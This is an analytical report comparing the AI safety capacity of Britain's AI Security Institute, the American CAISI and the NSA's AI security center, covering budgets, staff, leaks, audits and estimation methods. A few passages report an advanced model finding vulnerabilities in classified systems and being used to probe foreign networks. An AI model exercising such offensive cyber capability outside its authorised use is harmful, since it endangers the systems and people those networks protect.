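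Part of the money would pay for data centers that can run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The agencies cannot simply rent such machines commercially for secret work, because classified networks run on physically separate computers with stricter security. Officials therefore expected a long delay even if the money came at once. The administration was moving $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity sooner.

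The White House declined to discuss the shortage. Its spokesman, Steven Cheung, complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not deny the figure. The CIA, the NSA and ODNI declined to comment. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief data scientist, said on the record that the agencies needed the best chips and models "on a timeline that matches the threat". His statement supports the claim of a shortage but not the amount.

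As of May, Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, and there is no public sign that it has since done so. That is only weak evidence that the money was not approved, because approval would most likely appear only in a classified annex. A stronger reason to doubt approval is that the government was still running on stopgap funding in early December, and such funding rarely pays for new programs.

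Outsiders cannot tell whether the $9 billion is part of the published request for 2027. It would be 11 percent of the $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which did not grow, so other programs would have had to shrink. It would fit more easily into the military program, where it would be 55 percent of the $16.4 billion increase. It could also be in a classified line of the ordinary defense budget or in a separate request. An analyst who added $9 billion to the published $131.9 billion might therefore count it twice.

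### Why chips are not safety work

The request is 900 times the American civilian center's appropriation and more than 100 times UK AISI's budget. But it measures the ability to run AI models rather than safety capacity. The officials described agencies that wanted to use the tools for espionage, such as finding intercepted messages that analysts had overlooked. They also mentioned "testing", but an agency that tests whether a new model helps analysts may learn nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

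The same chips could run safety tests, so the safety share may not be zero. If the machines lasted five years, the purchase would cost $1.8 billion a year. One percent of that would be $18 million a year, nearly twice the American center's appropriation, and 0.1 percent would be $1.8 million. Nothing in the officials' account supports one share over the other. The computing would also be of little use without people who can design the tests.

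The officials said the chip shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. By July, CAISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its safeguards switched off, on a budget about a thousandth the size of the NSA's in 2013. Defense One (2026) reported in May that the NSA had been testing Anthropic's Mythos, also an advanced model, and agencies could do some work on unclassified networks. Still, the small civilian center was probably ahead of agencies with far more money on one important model.

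Details also changed as other outlets repeated the story. The Times wrote that the money was partly for physical infrastructure and that officials were still finalizing the NSA's contract with Anthropic. Ynetnews wrote that most of the money was for physical infrastructure and described the contract as signed. The original article is the better source on both points. An analyst could easily mistake the stronger version in a second outlet for new information.

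### Auditors and inspectors general

Auditors can demand documents, and they publish their methods, so their findings are usually more reliable than leaks. However, their reports cover only the parts of government that they can examine and publicly discuss.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review published on October 14, 2026. The Pentagon adopted six principles for building AI responsibly in 2021, and its Responsible AI Division helps teach staff about them. The division received permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts as of February 2026, and GAO judged that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

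This is a rare exact figure for safety staff inside the Defense Department. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a post, the three employees cost about $1 million a year, too little for an outsider to notice in a $58.5 billion request for AI and command systems. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, or about 100 for each employee. Authorized posts can also be a poor proxy for staff, since using them here would have overestimated the division's size more than threefold. The division is only one office, though, and other people at the Pentagon test AI systems within their own programs.

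GAO also surveyed officials from 10 of the projects, whose uses include identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

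The survey is good evidence that the problem exists, but ten projects are too few to show how common it is across the department. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12 to 74 percent of all projects. GAO's earlier audits found that the department could neither complete a list of its AI projects nor identify its AI workforce, which suggests that it could not supply a better figure.

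Inspectors general work inside departments and can often see secret programs that GAO cannot easily reach. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that defense offices and contractors had not consistently protected the data behind their AI projects. Some had neglected basic measures such as strong passwords and virus scans. The finding concerns AI security and includes no budget or headcount.

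Inspectors general have published much less about the NSA's AI work. The ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2024) sought records from the NSA, the Pentagon's inspector general and ODNI on the NSA's use of AI. Because the request was about use, even a full answer might not have revealed the size of the security center, which had opened months earlier.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, found that basic facts about military AI are often hidden from lawmakers as well as the public, and that the Pentagon has cut back its testing offices. A congressional committee's lack of public criticism of a program is therefore not evidence that the committee reviewed and approved it.

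### Britain's committee and public hearings

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee prints three asterisks where it has removed a secret figure or passage. Readers can therefore tell that a figure exists, and they can sometimes learn from the surrounding sentence what the committee was worried about.

The committee occasionally publishes a share instead of an amount. In its 2020 report on Russia, it disclosed that MI5 devoted 3 percent of its effort to all hostile state activity in 2008–09 and 14.5 percent by 2013–14. A similar percentage for GCHQ's work on AI security would be one of the most valuable numbers in this field, but the committee does not appear to have published one. An analyst could apply such a percentage to GCHQ's published staff total to get a rough headcount, but converting it to spending would require an estimate of GCHQ's secret budget.

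American hearings produce fewer numbers. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). If they were right, the government is weak at a task that counts toward safety capacity, because a developer can no longer enforce its safeguards on a stolen model. But former officials no longer see current budgets, and the agencies may be falling behind because they have too few people, are poorly organized or face a stronger opponent.

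Serving officials have current knowledge but choose their words carefully. When the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all AI models, he did not explain what "access" meant. ExecutiveGov listed several possibilities, including using a company-hosted service, running the model on government machines, and using it to test the security of classified networks. Only the last is clearly safety work. In May a member of Congress told reporters that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, which is an argument for using AI.

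### Which secrets reach the public

Leakers have their own motives, and reporters publish what readers will care about, so disclosures tend to involve large sums or open disputes. The main 2026 disclosures about AI at the NSA fit this pattern. One concerned $9 billion, and others came out of the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, including an Axios report in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) relayed that report and noted that about 40 organizations had access to the model, of which Anthropic had named only 12. The NSA was one of the roughly 28 unnamed organizations, and its access became news because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. None of these stories gave the budget or staff of the agency's AI security center.

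Motives can also distort the content. Officials who want Congress to approve $9 billion for chips have a reason to describe a severe shortage, while opponents have a reason to stress the cost. Their accounts may still be accurate. The amount is probably more reliable than the description of the need, because an official can check the amount against a document.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a government has 100 secret AI programs, of which 5 cost $1 billion each and 95 cost $10 million each, and that each large program has a 20 percent chance of leaking and each small one a 1 percent chance. On average, about one program of each size would leak. The average leaked program would cost about $520 million, while the true average is about $60 million. An outsider who took the leaks as typical would overestimate the average cost almost ninefold, and might conclude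 that half of all programs cost $1 billion when only 5 percent do.

By the same numbers, a lack of leaks is weak evidence that a program does not exist. An analyst who thought there was a 50 percent chance that a $10 million testing team existed should lower that estimate only to 49.7 percent after a year without a leak.

The 2013 leak had less of this bias because Snowden copied a whole budget document instead of passing on one disputed item. That makes it a better guide to the agencies' relative sizes than individual stories would have been. But the Post's editors chose what to print based on how sensitive it was, which again removed most of the small programs.

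Audits have a different bias because auditors look for failures and have little to write about when a team does its job well. GAO found seven vacant posts in one office, but a well-staffed office might never have appeared in an audit, so the finding does not mean that defense safety offices are generally 70 percent empty.

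## Comparing open and secret capacity step by step

The evidence on UK AISI, CAISSI and the NSA center supports few comparisons. UK AISI has far more money and staff than CAISSI, and both have published more tests of AI models than the NSA center. The NSA center can't be ranked on almost any other measure.

### The procedure

The comparison has seven steps:

1. Fix the definition of capacity and the unit to compare.
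2. Put all money into one year and one currency.
3. Enter direct observations, meaning facts that a body, its government or an auditor has published.
4. Where only a total exists, enter a bound.
5. Fill what remains with proxies, and note what each one misses.
6. Remove sources that repeat one another.
7. Rank two bodies only if their ranges do not overlap.

The table uses the same definition as before, and each column covers the team that does the work. The NSA column therefore covers only the agency's security center. Much of the reporting is about the agency as a whole, so the table marks entries based on that reporting as facts about the NSA.

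Budgets are best compared over American fiscal 2026, the latest complete year, which ended in September. It overlaps two British budget years, in which UK AISI's budgets were £69 million and £60 million, so its range is $80 million to $92 million at $1.33 to the pound. CAISI's range is $10 million to $15 million, depending on whether its loan is included. The other rows use the latest information available in December 2026.

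The table leaves out another £120 million for UK AISI because the British government announced it in October, after the comparison year ended. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by a trade association for technology companies, reports the announcement, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the amount to $161 million. Neither gives the number of years the money covers. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's planned annual budget from £60 million to £100 million, above the £69 million it had before the cut. Spent in a single year, it would triple the budget to £180 million.

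Upper and lower bounds aren't very useful for the NSA center, because estimates based on the published intelligence totals span a 500-fold range, and the center's money may not come from those totals. Job notices and published guidance don't narrow the range, so "unknown" is the most accurate entry for the center's budget and staff.

Direct observations can mislead too, when two bodies count different things. DSIT reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, while CAISSI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. A tester can evaluate the same model several times, so these figures do not show that CAISSI has tested more.

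### Removing repeated sources

Several stories about the NSA repeat the same reporting, so they aren't independent evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* both describe the secret $9 billion request for chips, but the first reprints a New York Times article and the second summarizes it, so they count as one source. ExecutiveGov credits the news site Nextgov/FCW for its account of the NSA deputy director's remarks in August, and the account matches DiMolfetta's article almost point for point, so those two also count as one.

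Accounts of the same event can also differ in strength. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and attributed this to the general who runs the NSA. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Warner and the official may have relied on the same briefing. The weaker claim is safer to record because both accounts support it.

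Two bodies can also share one piece of work. The NSA center works with CAISSI on evaluations, according to press reports cited in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. An evaluation they ran together would belong in both columns but should count only once in any American total.

### The completed table

The brackets give the kind of evidence behind each entry.

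| Part of capacity | UK AISI | CAISSI | NSA center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, fiscal 2026 | $80M–$92M (published budgets) | $10M–$15M (appropriation, without and with the loan) | Unknown (no published figure, no useful bound) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (the institute's own figure) | At most 93, probably no more than 42 (budget documents, cost per post) | Unknown (no published figure) |
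| Computing power | Priority use of machines worth over £1.5B; share used unknown (the institute's own figure) | Rented chips; amount unknown (its own test report) | Unknown; in May the NSA was short of the newest chips (press, unnamed officials) |
| Model access | More than 30 models tested; access before release (government reports) | More than 40 evaluations by May, some of unreleased models (its own statement) | Unknown; the NSA uses Mythos (press) and wants "all the models" (official's remarks) |
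| Authority | Advisory, with no regulatory powers (press analysis) | Advisory; NIST is consulted on the secret cyber benchmark (executive order) | Unknown for the center; the NSA's director decides which models the testing program covers (executive order) |
| Published output | Report on two years of model tests; joint report on Kimi K3 (publications) | Five assessments of Chinese models since September 2025, one of them joint (publications) | Security guidance, no model test results (publications) |

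The staff row does not measure how skilled the staff are. Transformer writes that many people think CAISSI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. A few people like him may matter more to a small center than ten more junior engineers.

The entry for the NSA's model access has changed during the year. Restrictions cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5 in June, and DiMolfetta reported in August that the administration had lifted them. A table compiled in late June would therefore have shown less access than one compiled two months later.

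### Which rankings survive

Three bodies and six rows allow 18 comparisons between pairs, and four of them pass the test of ranges that do not overlap.

UK AISI's budget is about four times CAISSI's even when both are adjusted for grants, computing and loans in the way least favorable to UK AISI. The October money will probably widen the gap. UK AISI's budget would still be larger if Congress enacted the $27 million the administration has requested for CAISSI.

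UK AISI also has more staff than CAISI, though the margin is narrower if the analyst uses only published limits. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while NIST's whole AI program has 93 positions. Those 93 positions exclude people whom other agencies lend to CAISI and people paid from its loan, so the figures don't quite prove that UK AISI has more staff. But CAISI's money would pay for far fewer than 93 people.

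The other two surviving rankings put UK AISI and CAISI each ahead of the NSA center on published model tests. The center's entry is a real zero because it has published guidance but no test results. These rankings show who informs the public, but they are weak evidence of who does the most testing, since CAISI kept testing models in June while it was reportedly under orders not to publish.

A fifth ranking still holds if we compare the NSA and CAISSI as institutions. The June executive order gave the NSA's director a decision over secret cyber testing and gave NIST only a consultative role. The director's power is limited because the testing is voluntary, and it belongs to the director personally, who could assign the work to another part of the agency.

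The remaining comparisons are inconclusive. UK AISI probably has more computing power than CAISI, because it has priority on national machines while CAISI rents chips out of a small budget, but neither publishes how much it uses. The two civilian bodies' access to models is too similar to rank, since both have tested unreleased models. The NSA center can't be compared with either on money, staff, computing power or access, because its entries are unknown.

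### Treating missing data as zero

If a table leaves classified spending blank, adding up the column counts that spending as zero. Total American spending on AI safety would then appear to be CAISI's $10 million, and the correct statement that CAISI has one-eighth of UK AISI's budget would become a claim that the United States spends one-eighth as much as Britain.

The second claim could be badly wrong. American spending would match UK AISI's budget of about $86 million if other US agencies spent about $76 million on safety, and nobody outside the government could rule that out. The amount needed to match Britain's total is somewhat larger, because GCHQ also does some safety work.

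It is better to write "at least $10 million" for the United States and "at least $80 million" for Britain. Both figures are lower bounds, so they cannot establish which country's total is larger.

### Treating a large total as a large safety program

The opposite error is to count too much spending as AI safety capacity. It would be easy to make this error with the $9 billion chip request, but the British Budget shows that it can happen with entirely public money. techUK counts more than £415 million for "AI security initiatives", of which UK AISI receives £120 million, or 29 percent. The rest goes to a biosecurity initiative (£165 million), a center for finding software vulnerabilities (£70 million) and the first phase of a "National Cyber Shield" (£60 million).

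Some of that is AI use by the definition in this comparison. The government says the biosecurity lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That could save many lives and help against an attacker who had used AI to design a pathogen, but the lab may never test an AI model. The biosecurity initiative also includes up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding those would bring the package to up to £615 million, five times the new money for UK AISI, but would count company donations as government spending.

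The same package can leave out safety work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents a new center in Manchester as a way to develop talent. techUK identifies what appears to be the same center as an AI cybersecurity body belonging to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, but lists it under regional growth and gives no amount. An analyst who counted the £415 million as British safety spending would therefore include a lab that may do no safety work and miss a center that probably does some.

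### How researchers estimate other secret budgets

Researchers have spent decades estimating military budgets that governments hide, and the best-known current case is China. China's announced annual defense budget leaves out some military costs. In *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Tian and Su (2021) started from the official figure and added items paid for elsewhere, such as the paramilitary police, the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers, and extra military research. Some of these items appear in other published budgets, and they had to estimate the rest. Their total for 2019 was $240 billion, compared with the official $183 billion.

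The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military gave a higher estimate, putting actual spending at 40 to 90 percent above the announced budget, or $330 billion to $450 billion. The top of that range is only about 36 percent above the bottom, though the range is still wide for a defense planner.

Adding items to a published base works well for the civilian institutes. For example, an analyst can add CAISSI's loan to its appropriation, or free computing to UK AISI's budget. The method cannot work for the NSA center because it has no published figure to start from. China's announced budget is incomplete, but it covers most of the total that researchers are trying to estimate.

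The CIA used a different approach, the building-block method, for the Soviet Union, whose published defense budget was close to useless. CIA analysts counted troops, tanks, ships and missiles, estimated what each cost, and added up the results. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. Its count of Soviet weapons hardly changed. The main reason for the increase was new information about prices, which showed that Soviet factories were less efficient than the CIA had assumed.

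IFP's estimate of what CAISSI needs is a building-block estimate in which the blocks are jobs and the people to do them. An outsider could try the same for the NSA center. Horizon's guide and the center's own publications suggest about seven jobs:

- testing companies' defenses in joint exercises
- helping companies vet their staff
- joint security research
- improving the security of data centers
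- evaluations with CAISSI
- technical help for Cyber Command's task force on top-secret networks
- published guidance

The first four come from a June presidential memorandum that told the center to help companies protect their technology, including from rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers. Horizon says only that the work "could include" these four.

If each job took between 3 and 30 people, the center would have 21 to 210 staff and cost between $7 million and $74 million a year at IFP's $350,000 a post. That range includes every budget CAISI might receive, so we can't tell from it which of the two would have more funding. The upper end is below UK AISI's budget only because the assumption stops at 30 people per job. At 35, the center would have 245 staff and cost the same as UK AISI.

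The CIA could see Soviet tanks from satellites, but nobody outside the government can count the NSA center's engineers. The estimate is therefore more useful for working out how many people the center would need to match a known budget. It would need about 29 to cost as much as CAISI's appropriation and 245 to cost as much as UK AISI. Either number is easily possible, since the NSA's cryptologic program had 35,000 employees in the budget leaked in 2013.

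The Soviet case also shows why headcounts, where they exist, are a better guide to capacity than an outsider's estimate of spending. When the CIA changed its prices, its estimate of Soviet spending doubled while the Soviet forces stayed the same size. Similarly, an analyst who assumed that NSA engineers cost $500,000 each instead of $350,000 would raise the center's estimated budget by 43 percent with no change in its staff.

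### Do secret agencies have far more capacity?

Some people think the civilian figures greatly understate the government's capacity because the real expertise is in the secret agencies. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, came close to this view in May when he described the NSA as "where our real computational brains are", according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He was arguing that the agency needed the best hacking tools, and he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. Around the same time, the White House proposed an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community, and Commerce officials resisted, according to a Washington Post report that Defense One described.

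The best evidence for this view is that the NSA has two things a civilian institute would struggle to get, which are one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent, by Horizon's account, and real secret networks to test models against. UK AISI and CAISI measured Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies tried Mythos on classified government systems, which are presumably much better defended than a typical company's.

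The New York Times has also reported, according to DiMolfetta, that the NSA is experimentally using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. When an agency learns how well a model finds weaknesses for its own hackers, it also learns how dangerous the model would be in someone else's hands. Some work that looks like AI use therefore produces the same information as a safety test, at least for cyberattacks.

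Other secret bodies besides the NSA also have relevant skills. Horizon notes that the Energy Department's national laboratories were the first to host leading AI models in classified settings, and that the three nuclear weapons laboratories have deep expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Even a complete NSA column in the table would not cover these laboratories.

But the evidence is much weaker outside cybersecurity and outside the United States. Nothing public shows that the NSA center tests whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or whether a model deceives its users. In Britain, according to an Axios report relayed by The Decoder, the intelligence services got access to Mythos through UK AISI, which suggests the open body was ahead of the secret ones, at least on access.

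The claim that the NSA has far more capacity than CAISSI would be hard to maintain if an audit found that the NSA's center had 15 people and that no other NSA team tested models. Evidence that the NSA relied on CAISSI's staff to build the secret benchmark would also count against the claim. The reported cooperation between the two centers doesn't settle the question, since the NSA could be lending its expertise or borrowing CAISSI's.

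### Does the money mostly buy the use of AI?

The opposite view, which has no obvious single advocate, is that secret agencies spend heavily on AI but do little to find out whether it is dangerous. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, makes a related argument in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He criticizes the choice of which risks to study and the secrecy around it, but makes no claim about budgets.

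This view has more evidence behind it than its lack of advocates suggests. The $9 billion chip request was mainly for espionage, the NSA reportedly uses Mythos for offensive operations, and the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts. The task force on top-secret networks relies on the NSA's security center, so even the safety team spends some of its time helping to deploy models.

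But a classified testing program would be much less likely to become public than a large purchase or a dispute with a supplier. The June memorandum also gave the NSA security work that has little to do with using AI, including helping to lead a joint strategy for managing AI risks across the national security agencies. These orders show that officials want the work done, but not that anyone has been hired to do it.

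The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about amounts and the second about shares. If the agencies spent $109 million on safety, one of the higher results of the earlier calculation, both views would be right, because the agencies would be spending more than UK AISI but 99 percent of their AI money would still go to other things. At the lowest result, $1.1 million, only the second view would be right.

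The public evidence supports the claim that safety receives a small share of secret AI spending. No disclosed program suggests more than a small share, and several suggest very little. The claim that the agencies do little testing in absolute terms is much less certain, and a single disclosure could refute it. If the NSA revealed that it had run 40 models through its classified benchmark, that would be about as many evaluations as CAISI had reported by May, whatever share of the NSA's budget they took.
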